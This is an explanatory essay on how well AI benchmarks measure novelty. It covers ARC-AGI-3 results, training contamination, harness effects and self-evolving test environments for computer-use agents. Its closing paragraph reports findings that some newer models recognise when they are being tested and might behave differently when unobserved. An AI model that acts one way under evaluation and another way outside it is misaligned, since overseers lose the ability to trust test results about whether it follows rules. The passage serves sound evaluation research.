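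With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. "Almost certain failure" is no longer true for small puzzle games with fixed rules, although it was a fair description in March. This doesn't show the same for large commercial games, because ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based, predictable and short.

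It is unclear how much the model had practised on similar games. Three had been public since July 2025, and a developer could have generated many more in the same style. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Extensive practice at working out the rules of small coloured grids could explain part of the score, though memorised solutions can't, because the private games have different mechanics.

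The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ for another reason, namely how much of its earlier reasoning the model kept. In the standard set-up, the model loses its hidden reasoning after each request and keeps only the notes it chose to write. The other set-up preserves the reasoning and compresses long conversations. At the same effort setting, this raised the score on the same games from 62.7% to 98.6%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Some of the failures in spring evidently happened because models lost information from earlier in the game.

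Other failures may have come from misreading the picture. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five new text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games, cleared every level of all five. The imitation isn't exact, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the semi-private ones. Still, the result suggests that the model could learn unfamiliar rules when they came in a form it could read easily.

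The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle. It notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game without a harness (software added to manage the model's interaction with the game) and 97.1% with one. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that models can read the grids, and that a harness designed around known games doesn't carry over to new ones. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is less certain because the harness let the model run code on its record of the game, and code can find objects that the model itself would overlook.

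Familiarity can also mislead a model. In notes on ARC Prize's review of the spring replays, ddxgz lists applying the wrong idea from a game in the training data as a common failure. A model that mistakes an unknown puzzle for Tetris may do worse than one that was never trained on Tetris. Pretraining therefore makes test results hard to interpret, since it can supply either the answer or a bad guess.

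### The price of keeping tasks new

Private games are the most direct remedy, but most researchers can't use them. *Schema* (2026), which proposes a method for learning unknown environments, reports results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games because the other sets aren't available for general academic use. Developers may have studied those 25 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system that scored 100% on them in July 2026, and ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% by replaying human solutions.

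Outsiders must therefore trust the foundation to run the real test. They must also trust that nothing leaks, since testing a commercial model means sending every screen of a semi-private game to the model's provider. The games are also expensive to make. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and paid them at least $56,000 in participation fees alone. The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% cost another $26,000.

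A generator can produce new tasks with little effort, even after the model's training has ended. But if it changes only the layout of a game the agent already knows, the rules are still familiar. A generator that also invents rules, as XLand 2.0's does, is more useful until developers gain access to it. They can then train the agent on millions of its games, after which the test no longer measures how well the agent handles something new.

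A third approach changes the tasks as the agents improve. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate software such as Chrome and LibreOffice. In each round, several agents attempt the current tasks. A program then uses the recordings to find tasks that have become too easy, and writes harder tasks based on them or adds software features that no task has yet covered. The original tasks used less than 20% of the features the researchers listed for these applications. Other programs write the checks for whether an agent succeeded.

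Scores fell for every agent:

| Agent | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.0 | 61.2 | 49.3 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 73.0 | 59.5 | 46.1 |

The tasks got harder and the marking changed, but the agents didn't get worse. The original scores are the percentage of tasks completed in full, while the later ones include partial credit. Kimi's score rose from 64.8 in the first round to 66.6 in the second, although the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 41% to 32%.

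To keep the rounds comparable, Wang and colleagues require each new task to preserve a "lineage anchor", the central demand of the task it came from. A spreadsheet task might keep its pivot table but gain more data and more steps. The anchor identifies what the two tasks have in common, but it doesn't put their scores on the same scale. If a new agent scores 60 in round 4, it looks worse than Kimi did in round 1. We can tell that the new agent is better only by comparing it with Kimi's round 4 score of 53.6.

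Rerunning the old agents in every round would solve this, as long as their makers still offer them. Repeating some tasks in every round, as examiners reuse a few questions to compare one year with the next, would take less work, but the repeated tasks would gradually end up in training data. Choosing the next tasks based on the agents' own attempts creates a subtler bias. An agent that took no part in the earlier rounds may have an advantage because the tasks weren't selected to be hard for it. Wang and colleagues look for evidence across several agents to avoid targeting the quirks of one, which should reduce this bias but not remove it.

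Automatic marking adds further uncertainty. The checks agreed with human judges on 84% of attempts, and the four agents in the table are only nine points apart in round 4, though the ranking may still be right if the errors affect all of them equally. A more fundamental problem is that a harder LibreOffice task isn't necessarily unfamiliar. Every feature has a manual, which the model has probably read, so this method can make a test difficult again without making its subject new.

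A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even when the task is new to it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in a replayed hacking scenario but more often said they were in a test, so they might behave differently outside one. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. This probably matters little for a puzzle score, since an agent usually has no reason to play badly in a test, but it matters a great deal when the probe is meant to show whether an agent will break a rule when nobody seems to be watching.
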